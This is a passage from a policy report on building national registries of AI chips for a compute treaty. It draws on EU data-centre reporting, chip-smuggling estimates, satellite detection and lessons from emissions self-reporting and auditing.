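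A national authority could still use the database to decide which sites to question first. AI servers draw unusually high power for the floor space they occupy, so the authority could divide each site's installed power by its computer-room floor area and look for high values. In the first reporting round, German data centres averaged about 1.1 kW per square metre. A rack with four eight-chip H100 servers can draw 41 kW, so a room full of such racks should stand out. This method would miss a small AI cluster in a large ordinary data centre, and it works only if operators have reported both figures correctly.

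### The first round of reports

The accounting firm EY and two research institutes wrote the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (July 2025). The study compares the number of reports received by 20 June 2025, nine months after the deadline, with an estimate of how many data centres each country had.

| Country | Estimated data centres | Reports | Share |
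|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia | 173 | 0 | 0% |
| All 27 EU countries | 2,199 | 770 | 35% |

(Estonia did send figures for three data centres, but as ranges that the consultants couldn't use.)

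The study's conclusion describes the 35% as a share of "eligible" data centres, but its data can't support this. Some of the 2,199 are probably below 500 kW and had no duty to report, and the consultants found no source that showed how many. They knew of 608 reports from data centres above the threshold, which would mean a compliance rate of 28% if all 2,199 were above it, or 55% if only half were.

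The estimate of 2,199 may also be too low. It comes mainly from Data Center Map, a website where operators list their sites voluntarily, mostly to find customers. A company that trains models in its own building has no commercial reason to list it there. So the data centres that matter most to a treaty could be missing from both the reports and the estimate.

Governments caused some of the delay. Germany and the Netherlands sent their data late, and Ireland struggled to set up a system to collect it. According to the study, these three countries have more than a third of the EU's data centres. Some countries can fine operators that don't report, but reporting was low in the first year, so the threat of fines seems to have had little effect.

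A more basic problem is that no member state could supply the total number of data centres on its territory. The Commission had no complete list of operators, so it relied partly on trade associations to pass on its reminders. A government that based a treaty declaration on this database could state how many data centres had reported, but not how many had failed to.

Operators also found the form hard to complete. At a workshop, 75% of the 71 people who answered rated the experience difficult or fairly difficult. In a much smaller survey, about 40% of respondents finished in under two hours and another 40% needed more than eight. Eight hours is still far less than the 333 that BIS expected each company to spend.

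### Errors in the reports

The consultants tested whether the figures were plausible and judged those from about 77% of the reporting data centres reliable. The test is fairly weak because a false figure within the normal range would pass.

Many reported figures still failed plausibility checks. One test divided a data centre's electricity use by its installed power to get the number of hours it would have run at full load. Nearly a third of the results were missing or implausible, and some exceeded the 8,760 hours in a year.

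The average installed power also looks badly wrong. The study gives it as 17.1 MW, while the median is only 1.3 MW. A few huge sites could explain the gap, but the average site would then have run at about a tenth of its installed power, which is hard to believe. Computing equipment reportedly used an average of 15.5 million kWh a year per site, equivalent to a steady draw of about 1.8 MW.

A likelier explanation is that some operators entered watts instead of kilowatts. One such mistake at a 1.3 MW site would raise the EU average by about 1.8 MW, so fewer than ten would be enough. The reported figures add up to about 12 GW, enough to power nearly ten million H100s. A government that declared such a total would seem either to be hiding millions of chips or to be incompetent.

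Automatic checks could easily prevent these mistakes. The European database had none in the first round, though some national platforms did, and the consultants recommended warnings for implausible entries. They also found that some national systems don't keep a full history of changes. A compute registry would need one, because inspectors would want to know whether an operator had altered its figures shortly before a visit.

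### Why colocation operators couldn't report everything

Just over half the data centres that reported were colocation sites, whose operators don't own the servers. The European Commission study gives several reasons why these operators struggled with reporting. Tenants control the data from their own machines, and contracts often forbid the operator to share it without consent. A building with many tenants may have no combined record of the equipment, and the tenants may not all measure the same things.

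In the first two reporting rounds, the regulation let a colocation operator that couldn't get enough data on servers and storage give an estimate and state how much of the floor area it covered. An operator can also calculate server capacity from tenants that account for at least 90% of the new servers' power, and extrapolate to the rest. Such estimates are reasonable for energy statistics but would leave a serious gap in a chip inventory. In a building with 50 MW of new servers, the remaining 5 MW could be one tenant's cluster of 3,900 H100s, and the operator could fill in the form without knowing that the cluster existed.

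The regulation also lets operators collect figures from their tenants through an anonymous internal system, which protects tenants that don't want the operator or other tenants to know what equipment they have. For a treaty, though, someone in government has to know who owns the chips. Tenants could file directly with the national authority under a code number. The operator would list its tenants by code, with the power each one uses, and would not see their reports.

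Some operators would prefer to report less about their tenants, and suggested to the consultants that the form leave out customers' IT specifications in certain cases. The consultants recommended setting separate requirements for colocation sites and reviewing questions with no direct link to energy efficiency, such as those on data traffic. This makes sense for an energy database, but a treaty authority might want to keep the traffic questions, because developers who spread a training run over several sites need fast links between them.

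### The rating scheme of 2026

On 21 September 2026 the European Commission published its *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), which will use the reported data to rate individual sites. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, had two months to scrutinise it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). The first rating labels should appear in 2027.

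The labels will reveal little about a site's computing. In the March draft, the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), the energy class depends on power usage effectiveness, a site's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A site scores well if it uses little energy for cooling and other overheads, so a building full of H100s and a building full of web servers could both get an A, which requires a ratio of 1.15 or less. The Uptime Institute, an advisory firm for data-centre operators, criticised the draft in *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) for ignoring the efficiency of the computing equipment itself. According to the institute, the draft also changed the 2024 reporting rules, but mainly by adding four definitions and revising others.

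The European Commission wants the scheme to make energy and water use more transparent and to let people compare data centres in the same region (*EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres*, 2026). It also hopes that ratings will encourage better designs while the EU plans to triple its data-centre capacity. It intends to propose minimum performance standards in the second quarter of 2027.

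Industry groups objected to both plans. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a trade association for technology companies, said that setting performance standards now would be premature and potentially harmful, and wanted the EU to phase them in as evidence improved. Writing for CCIA, which had also criticised the American reporting rule, Peters (2026) argued in *EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* that the ratings neglect differences in engineering and location.

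Both objections have some merit. The Commission's own consultants noted that data centres in the Nordic countries can achieve low ratios much more easily than those in Greece, and data with so many errors is a poor basis for strict standards. But the objections concern how to judge a data centre's performance, and a simple count of its chips doesn't depend on the climate.

The best chance to improve the form may come at the scheme's first review, due by the end of 2028. According to *Sustainability labelling for European data centres*, the law firm Linklaters' summary of a later draft, the review would consider both performance indicators for computing equipment and audits of some reported data. A better performance indicator would probably require operators to identify their AI chips.

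The Commission might find it harder to add a chip count for the sake of a treaty. It makes these rules under an energy directive, which limits the indicators to matters such as energy, water, temperature and waste heat. Officials could argue that they can't judge how efficiently a site computes without knowing which chips it has. If a court or a member state rejected that argument, the EU would need a new law.

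### The Cloud and AI Development Act

On 3 June 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Cloud and AI Development Act*, which aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years and reduce dependence on foreign cloud companies. Article 15 would have the Commission monitor the computing capacity available in the EU, the demand for data-centre capacity, and the gap between them.

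This comes close to a duty to map computing power, but the article doesn't require operators to report anything. It also doesn't specify a unit or mention AI chips. The Commission could meet the requirement without listing any sites, by estimating each region's capacity from market research, much as CAICT once estimated China's total from server sales.

Other parts of the proposal would help authorities learn about new sites early. Each country where companies are building data centres would have to designate at least one "acceleration zone" with faster permits. An office in each country would help operators in these zones with building permits, grid connections and reporting duties throughout a project's life. If that office also asked how many AI chips each project would house, the national authority could create a registry entry before the chips arrived. Existing data centres and new ones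 outside the zones would still need a separate reporting duty.

### Training computation under the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, already requires most developers of general-purpose models to document the computation used for training. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and the developer must then notify the Commission.

This information describes models and doesn't show where the hardware is. At 40% of their top speed, 10,000 H100s could reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days, and 2,500 could do so in about four months. The developer could have rented the chips in Finland or Texas, because the Act covers models on the EU market wherever the developer trained them. Like the FRONTIER Act proposed in the United States, this duty doesn't cover cloud companies that develop no models.

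The figures could still help authorities find gaps in their records. The documentation must also include the training time, and dividing the operations by that time gives the hardware's average speed. A run of 10^25 operations in 29 days needs at least 4,000 H100s, even if they work at their full FP16 speed throughout. If the developer said it had trained the model in France, and no French data centre had reported a cluster of that size, the French authority would know that its records were incomplete and could ask the developer about the missing cluster.

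## Checking a registry against sales, power and customs records

Few clusters missing from the registry will be discovered through a developer naming the country where it trained a model, as in the French example, so a national authority needs checks that cover every owner. The broadest check compares the number of registered chips with the number that should be in the country.

### The material balance

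A material balance calculates the expected number from past stock and recorded movements:

expected stock = opening stock + domestic supply + imports − exports − retirements

Nuclear accounting offices do the same calculation for uranium and plutonium. For chips, domestic supply means deliveries from manufacturers in the country to buyers there. The table shows one year in a hypothetical country.

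| Item | Chips |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 1,000,000 |
| Received (domestic supply and imports) | + 600,000 |
| Exported | − 50,000 |
| Retired | − 80,000 |
| Expected stock | 1,470,000 |
| Registered stock | 1,410,000 |
| Unexplained | 60,000 |

The gap of 60,000 H100s is only 4% of the expected stock, but those chips have a combined speed of 5.9 × 10^19 OP/s at FP16, more than half that of a 10^20 OP/s cluster.

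The gap may have an innocent explanation, because chips take time to get from the maker to a rack. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for estimating who owns AI chips assumes that this delay fell during 2025 for CoreWeave, a large American cloud company, from three months to about five weeks by late in the year. At 600,000 chips a year, five weeks of deliveries come to about 58,000. If the opening stock included chips in transit and the registry didn't, the delay alone would explain nearly the whole gap. To prevent this mismatch, the authority could have distributors and server makers report the chips they hold on the same date as everyone else.

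The sum can also balance when the registry is wrong. If the authority takes its opening stock from the registry, any chips that owners hid before the first count are missing from both sides and will never show up in the balance. The authority would do better to build the first opening stock from several years of sales records. Owners can also invent exports and retirements, so the authority should ask for the other country's import record or for proof of destruction.

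Errors can also cancel out. If a registry misses one Rubin and counts four H100s twice, its total in H100-equivalents at FP16 doesn't change, so each chip model needs its own balance. Ideally each large owner would have one too. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, though Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at its sites. That gap of about 50,000 is over a third of the company's imports but would be easy to overlook in a national total of 1.5 million. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the chips reached China.

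### Estimating missing facilities from two lists

A material balance shows how many chips are missing but not where they are. To estimate how many facilities are missing from the registry, the authority can compare it with an independent list. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way, by marking some fish, releasing them and checking how many in the next catch are marked.

Suppose the registry has 400 facilities, an electricity company's list has 300, and 240 appear on both. The registry therefore contains 240 of the 300 facilities on the utility list, or 80%. If it also contains 80% of all the facilities in the country, the total is 400 ÷ 0.8 = 500. In general:

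estimated total = (number on list A × number on list B) ÷ number on both

The two lists together contain 460 different facilities, so about 40 are on neither. The authority can start by contacting the 60 that appear only on the utility's list.

Chance alone would put the total between roughly 480 and 520, but that range is misleadingly narrow because the method assumes that being on one list makes a facility no more likely to be on the other. A company that hides a cluster from the government will probably also generate its own power or use a false customer name. If 50 such sites are missing from both lists, the real total is 550, but the estimate stays at 500 because none of the three numbers used to calculate it changes.

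The same error can occur when owners are honest, because large facilities are more likely to be on both lists. Suppose that 240 of the registered facilities and 230 of those on the utility list are large, with 220 on both. That leaves 160 small facilities on the registry and 70 on the utility list, with only 20 on both. Estimating each group separately gives about 251 large facilities and 560 small ones, or about 811 in total. The pooled estimate of 500 was therefore too low by more than 300 facilities, nearly all of them small.

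Clerical mistakes raise the estimate instead. If officials fail to match 20 of the facilities on both lists because the utility lists them under a landlord's name, the overlap falls to 220 and the estimate rises to 545. Permanent facility numbers would help prevent this if utilities recorded them too.

The result is best read as a minimum. It also counts buildings rather than chips, so the 40 missing buildings could hold a few hundred chips in total or include a 50,000-chip cluster.

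### Sales records and smuggling

Chipmakers' sales records are the obvious source for the supply side of the balance, but they often don't show which data centre receives the chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the US Senate on 3 December 2026 that the company sells chips to computer manufacturers, which build them into systems for data centres and cloud companies (Deccan Chronicle's *Computers Being Smuggled With Our Chips* (2026)). The first buyer is often in a different country from the final one. According to Epoch AI, companies based in Taiwan provided about 20% of Nvidia's revenue in its latest financial year. Nvidia estimated that 76% of these companies' data-centre purchases were for customers in the United States and Europe, so a balance based on the first buyer's address would greatly overstate the number of chips in Taiwan.

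Some chips never have an outside buyer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google holds roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power, mostly in chips of its own design. Through 2025, Google kept all the chips it designed and rented out computing time on them. For these chips, the authority would need delivery records from Broadcom, which supplies them to Google.

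Public sales figures aren't detailed enough to check a registry. Nvidia doesn't consistently break down its sales by chip model, so outsiders must infer quantities from revenue and prices (Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales estimates). A government could demand Nvidia's shipping lists instead.

Smuggling is harder to fix, because the original sales record may be accurate. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang told the same Senate hearing he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. Epoch AI estimates that public allegations about diverted or missing chips add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about half of them from a single American case against employees of the server maker Supermicro. Courts have not yet tested most of these claims, and investigators have surely missed other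 cases.

Epoch AI therefore made two estimates of how many chips had been smuggled to China. One adjusts the allegations for false claims and undetected cases, and gives a median of about 530,000. The other multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by their likely sales, and gives about 700,000. The combined median is 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The two estimates roughly agree, which is mildly reassuring, but both depend on guesses. Epoch AI assumed that investigators had found about a quarter of the diverted chips, partly because that is the detection rate for tax evasion. Even so, the combined median would more than account for the gap of about 500,000 between China's official total for the end of 2025 and Epoch AI's count of the country's chips.

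Smuggling affects the balances of the source and destination countries differently. Suppose smugglers move 60,000 chips from the invented country to a neighbour. The invented country has a record of the chips arriving but not of them leaving, so its balance shows 60,000 missing. The neighbour has no import record, so if the new owners don't register the chips, its balance shows no discrepancy. The country that received the smuggled chips would look more honest than the one that lost them. A treaty body that saw both balances would at least know that 60,000 chips were missing from one country, but not where they had gone.

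Chips missing from a registry are hard to find in customs records. International customs codes don't separate AI servers from other large computers, so officials would have to pick out likely shipments by price, and smugglers can declare a false price. Chips can also arrive in small shipments that add up over time. Some of the Chinese sellers in Epoch AI's evidence moved only dozens of chips a month. Within the EU there is often no customs record to check, because goods can move between member countries, such as from Germany to Poland, without a declaration.

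### Tracking chips from factory to site

Serial numbers make the balance much more useful. If makers report the serial number of every chip they ship, the authority can cross off the registered numbers to get a list of the 60,000 missing chips. It can then ask the first buyer of each chip where it went.

Koopmanschap and Barten describe a stricter system that would track every new AI chip through fabrication, testing, packaging and installation in a monitored facility. They think it could work because so few companies are involved. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, fabricates almost all advanced processors and dominates packaging, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. Each chip model needs a fixed amount of this memory, so the memory makers' deliveries would give an independent check on how many chips a packaging plant could have produced.

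They think such tracking should work whatever the treaty's threshold, although thefts in transit matter more when a violation takes fewer chips. They looked only at technical feasibility and left out legal and commercial obstacles, which might well be harder to overcome. A country with no chip factories would depend on foreign companies or the treaty body for the lists. Tracking also does not help find chips that makers have already sold.

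Serial number labels can also be faked. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a committee of the US House of Representatives cites an investigation by the technology news site The Information into smugglers who had already sent servers to China. When the smugglers heard that an inspection was coming, they copied the servers' serial numbers and attached the copies elsewhere. An inspector who looked for 59 randomly chosen numbers could have found every one. Inspections at short notice would leave less time for this, and an identity stored inside the chip should be much harder to fake than a sticker.

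Nvidia has begun to check chip locations remotely. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company announced it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) to run its Fleet Intelligence software. The software uses server data and signal travel times to judge whether chips are where they should be. It covers more than 100,000 processors, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is a small part of the world's stock, and the new rule leaves out American sites and other makers' chips. Still, a company is now using a kind of location check that Scher and Thiergart had expected to take two to four years. A national authority would need a legal right to the results.

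### Power records, permits and satellite images

The simplest check on a known site is to compare its power capacity with its number of chips. CoreWeave disclosed that it added 197,000 processors and 290 MW of capacity in 2024, which Epoch AI calculates as 1.47 kW per processor. This is a little more than an H100's 1.275 kW share of its server's power because it includes other computing equipment in the building. At that rate, the invented data centre with 10,000 H100s should have about 15 MW. If the grid operator has allocated it 25 MW, the authority should ask what the other 10 MW is for, since it could power almost 7,000 more H100s. The company may just be planning to expand.

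Finding unknown sites through their electricity use is harder, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw a steady load day and night, as data centres do. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency sites with a combined capacity of over 10,000 MW. Registers of large electricity users, such as PJM's, narrow the search only for sites whose load is above the register's threshold.

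Building permits can fill part of this gap. Data centres normally have backup diesel generators, and in the United States these need air-quality permits that list the number and size of the generators. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database explains that backup capacity often matches a site's peak demand but is increasingly far below it at the largest AI sites. Companies also change their plans after filing them. Many local governments don't publish permits online, though a national government can require copies.

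Satellite images show what a company has actually built. Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, rows of generators and a substation, then estimates the site's power from the number and size of its cooling fans. Where it had another figure for comparison, its estimates were 77% to 118% of that figure. The estimates can also be badly wrong. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, an implausible figure for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside to count, yet one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

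Satellite detection weakens below about 10 MW, as the classifier that missed four small data centres showed. Above that size, a data centre usually needs large chillers or cooling towers, which stand out on a small building. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. The 10 MW figure comes from one study, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that intelligence agencies may do better. But they also think that an owner who tried hard enough might hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

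Even a good image leaves the chip count uncertain. When Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a site has, it infers the chip model from its own estimates of what the owner has bought. Officials shouldn't treat a count made this way as independent confirmation of the owner's purchases.

### Inventories from public sources

Researchers have found it much easier to work out who owns AI chips than where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but located the facilities that house only 15%. (These "chips" are almost certainly H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI puts Google's quarter of the world total at about 5 million H100-equivalents.)

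The 15% figure is out of date. In November 2025, the database covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents then delivered (Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025)). By September 2026 it covered an estimated 44% of global AI computing power at 86 sites (Epoch AI's *AI data centers*), and by 3 December Epoch AI put the figure at 46%. The 90% range is 30% to 79%. Companies opened some huge sites in that year, but much of the increase probably came from Epoch AI looking at more places. Many of the remaining chips may be in ordinary commercial data centres that nobody has yet looked up, particularly those below 100 MW.

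Epoch AI estimated the ownership figures from financial data and did not track the chips themselves. It took the revenue Nvidia reported from its biggest customers, divided it among them using analysts' estimates, and adjusted the results to fit the companies' capital spending. The adjustment raised Meta's share for 2025 from about 11% to 13%. The dataset also doesn't record which country the chips are in, so it can be used to check a worldwide total but not a national declaration.

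Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. That seems too confident, because an error in the underlying data can be as large as the limit itself. In April 2026 Epoch AI discovered that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, which had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents (Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026)).

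Governments are better placed than Epoch AI to find computing power because they can require owners to answer questions. Five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, so a US law requiring them to list their sites would locate far more of it than satellites have. The authority could then focus on the smaller owners.

Public sources give a much poorer inventory outside the United States. For *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) searched for data-centre projects in 193 countries and found 775 in 123 of them. They used an AI search tool to find news articles, government announcements and industry reports, and checked the details by hand. They wanted to learn which governments could claim legal authority over the sites, but the dataset is also a fair test of how much a registry could record without asking anyone to report.

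Checking a registry against Richardson and colleagues' list of data centre projects would be of limited use. They could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects, which made up 36% of the total investment. Most projects' chip counts weren't public, so they used investment as a rough measure of computing power. Some entries cover several buildings, and others describe data centres that nobody had built yet. The researchers also warn that some countries deliberately under-report, with particular gaps in China. They stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, so the list misses two years of rapid construction.

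A national authority could still use such a dataset to find companies to contact, but it would be a bad choice for the two-list estimate if the authority had also built its own list from the news. Both lists would contain the projects that companies and ministers had announced, and the large overlap would make the estimate of what was missing too low.

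## How accurate company emissions reports are

A compute registry would depend heavily on what companies report about themselves. Nobody knows how accurate their reports on AI chips would be, but companies have reported their pollution for decades, and researchers have compared some of those reports, and the official totals, with independent measurements. The reported and measured amounts often disagree, sometimes by a factor of three or more. A company may have used an inaccurate formula, left out a source of pollution, filled in the form carelessly or lied. Inspectors can count chips, so bad formulas would matter much less for a compute registry, but the other causes would remain.

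### Toxic chemicals and air monitors

The US Toxics Release Inventory covers more than 600 chemicals and groups of chemicals. Every year, factories report how much of each they release, and they can estimate the amount from the best information they have.

*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared factories' reported air emissions with readings from Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) pollution monitors. Factories had reported large drops, but the monitors did not always record similar falls. This suggests that some reports were inaccurate but does not prove it, because a monitor picks up chemicals from every source nearby, including traffic and factories too small to report.

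The same study tested the first digits of the reported numbers. Many sets of measurements that range from very small to very large roughly follow Benford's law, under which the share of numbers that begin with the digit d is log₁₀(1 + 1/d), so about 30% begin with 1 and under 5% begin with 9. If the monitors' readings follow this pattern, honest reports should too. The reports for lead and nitric acid, both heavily regulated, did not fit the pattern. Some factories may have invented their figures, but rounding can also distort the digits.

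The digit test would probably fail for chips, because companies buy them in standard quantities. Checking whether the reported chips make up a whole number of servers is simpler and might work. Most H100s come in servers of eight, so if a company reported 9,995 of them, an official could ask about the three left over.

Some errors in the inventory were plainly careless. NACWA, an association of American sewage utilities, described a comparison of factories' reports with the utilities' own monitoring of industrial wastewater. Factories had reported releasing acids that they had used up in neutralising their wastewater, when they should have reported zero. The mistake made them look more polluting than they were, so it is very unlikely that they meant to deceive anyone.

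Other factories never filed reports. Officials in Minnesota looked for them and found many, but these were mostly smaller polluters, and adding them barely changed the totals. That would be reassuring for a treaty concerned only with the largest clusters, but small owners who never file could be the main problem under the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents.

### Methane leaks that the formulas miss

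Oil and gas companies have traditionally estimated much of their methane emissions by counting equipment and multiplying by an average leak rate, called an emission factor. A company with 1,000 well sites and an official factor of 1 kg an hour per site would report 1,000 kg an hour. If broken equipment at ten of those sites leaks 200 kg an hour per site, the true total is nearly 3,000 kg an hour, and the company has reported about a third of its emissions while following the rules.

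Aerial surveys suggest that errors of this size do occur. Researchers combined about a million aerial measurements of sites in six US regions that produce 52% of the country's onshore oil and 29% of its gas, and used simulations to add the leaks too small to detect from the air. They estimated that methane emissions ranged from 0.75% of gas production in one region to 9.63% in another. The average was about 3%, roughly three times the figure in the national inventory. The environmental group EDF found in a separate measurement campaign that US oil and gas emissions were more than four times the EPA's estimate.

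Both comparisons use the government's estimates rather than each company's own report, so they can't show how much of the gap comes from inaccurate emission factors and how much from omitted sources. They are also poor evidence of lying, since a company can badly underestimate its emissions while using the official method.

A change in reporting method can greatly change the reported figures even if companies leak no more gas, just as China's reported computing power could jump when officials changed the unit. *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America’s Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026) reports that after the Biden administration revised the methane reporting rule, an industry consultant predicted in 2025 that some companies' reported emissions would rise four to ten times. In spring 2026, another consultant expected a rise of only about 16%. The gas producer EQT has since named the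 revised rule as one reason its reported methane emissions rose in 2025.

### Factories that paid their own auditors

The best evidence on deliberate false reporting comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 its most polluting factories have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator. The rules barred an audit firm from working for the same factory for more than three years in a row and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports, but the factory chose and paid its auditor.

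Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator. They took 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed 233 of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees (about $900). Factories under the old system paid an average of 24,000, which was usually too little to cover the measurements.
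- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings best matched the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

The researchers also sent engineers to some of the factories under the old system, where auditors didn't expect them. Auditors had reported that 93% of these factories were within the legal limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, but the engineers found that only 41% were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. An auditor who makes up a figure has good reason to choose one in that band, because it puts the factory within the limit without looking suspiciously low.

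Across all the pollutants, about 56% of the engineers' readings were within the limits, but the auditors reported a share 29 percentage points higher. The new rules reduced this gap by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution under the new rules, so the improvement can't have come only from better auditors joining the scheme.

Six months after the last audits, factories under the new rules were also polluting less than those under the old ones, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest factories had cleaned up. A few extreme readings account for part of that difference, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed.

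The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show which of them mattered most. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when a bonus for accuracy was introduced, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. But the bonus began for all the factories in that group at the same time, so this evidence is weaker than the main result.

The new rules did not make reporting more complete. Each year about 30% of the factories under them filed no audit, about the same share as under the old system, although the legal penalty was closure and the loss of water and electricity. Some factories claimed that they were exempt, and the regulator couldn't easily contradict them because it had no definitive list of factories that needed an audit. Duflo and colleagues had to start with 633 likely candidates and drop 160 after collecting more detail.

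### Forged coal tests in China's carbon market

Under-reporting is more directly profitable in a carbon market, where every tonne has a price. China's national market bases each power company's obligations partly on the carbon content of the coal it burns. In the market's early years, a plant that didn't test its coal had to use a deliberately high default value, so a favourable test could save it a lot of money.

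In March 2022 China's environment ministry publicly accused four consulting and testing firms of misconduct that included forging test reports and helping to prepare fake coal samples. The firms worked for the companies whose emissions they were helping to determine. The case is probably the closest parallel to an AI treaty that limits computing power, because in both settings an owner could profit from reporting a lower number and pay a specialist to produce it. But the accusations don't show how common the practice was, since investigators presumably started with firms they already suspected.

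### How the EPA checks greenhouse gas reports

The US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program covers about 8,200 large emitters, according to *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement* (Chemnick, 2026). The EPA runs thousands of automated checks on the reports and follows up on suspicious ones itself, rather than relying on private auditors or the companies' word alone.

The first checks run while the company is still filling in the form. EPA's *Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program Report Verification* (2017) compares them to the warnings in tax software. The company can override most of them, but it can't submit a report with critical data missing. It then certifies that the report is true, accurate and complete, and the EPA runs a second set of checks:

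- whether each figure is within a possible range, such as 0 to 8,784 for the hours a machine ran in a year
- whether a facility is an outlier among similar ones
- whether related figures agree, such as quarterly amounts and the annual total
- whether the report matches what the facility told other agencies
- whether a figure has changed oddly since the previous year.

The limit on hours alone would have caught some of the impossible entries in the EU's data-centre reports.

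EPA staff review each flag and contact the company if they think it shows a real error. The company then has 45 days to correct the report or explain why the figure is right, and can ask for 30 more, according to the agency's guidance.

In the early years, the checks led the EPA to contact many facilities about their reports. According to an EPA memo, *Evaluation of Alternative Verification Approaches For Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule Subparts* (Grogan-McCulloch, 2013), the agency ran about 1,400 checks for 2010 and contacted 2,360 of the 6,700 facilities that reported, or 35%. For 2011 it ran about 3,700 checks and contacted 3,440 of 8,000, or 43%. The EPA was checking more things for 2011 and some industries were reporting for the first time, so the higher rate doesn't mean that companies had become more careless. Not every contact was about a real error, but many companies did send in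 corrected reports, so the memo rejects relying on self-certification alone.

In the memo, the EPA also considered relying on inspections, but even 100 visits a year would reach only 1.25% of the facilities. It preferred to check every report by computer and use the results to choose which facilities to visit. This argument is weaker for AI chips, which are more concentrated. Epoch AI's database attributed about 44% of the world's AI computing power to 86 sites in September 2026, so 100 visits could cover all of those sites.

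The EPA also considered private verifiers but rejected them, partly because they would cost each facility thousands of dollars, and partly because the agency would have to examine possible conflicts of interest whenever a company hired one. It also thought that one office with all the data would notice outliers that a verifier at a single plant would miss. Private verification would also delay publication until eight to ten months after companies had filed, since the EPA would still want to run its own checks afterwards.

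Companies worried that the figures behind their calculations would reveal trade secrets. As one solution, the memo describes software that takes in the confidential figures, calculates the emissions, checks for errors and then discards the inputs. The EPA would see the result and any warnings, and the company would keep the inputs in case of an inspection. A registry could use something similar for sensitive details such as how busy a cluster is, but not for serial numbers, because inspectors need a list that the owner can't later rewrite.

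### The proposal to end most reporting

On 16 September 2025 the EPA proposed to permanently end reporting for 46 categories of emitter (EPA, *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025*, 2026). It also proposed to suspend most reporting by the oil and gas industry until 2034 (EPA list of rule notices).

The EPA has not made either change final, so companies must still report, but their figures for 2025 are not yet due. The agency first moved the deadline from 31 March to 30 October 2026, then on 8 October postponed it again to 10 March 2027. EPA (2026) explained that the extra time would let industries benefit from any changes it might still make to the rules for 2025. If the agency finishes the repeal before March, many of the 2025 reports may never be due.

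The Biden administration's reporting requirement for large computing clusters ended in a day because it rested on an executive order. The greenhouse gas rule is a full regulation, and it has lasted almost 15 months since the proposal to remove most of its requirements. But if a government keeps postponing the filing deadline, it gets no more data than if it had repealed the rule. A law creating a compute registry should therefore set the filing date itself, or at least limit how often officials can move it.

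Some states are expanding their own reporting rules in the meantime, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting*. These rules preserve some of the information, but a country that had to compile a treaty declaration from state records would have gaps wherever a state had no rule.

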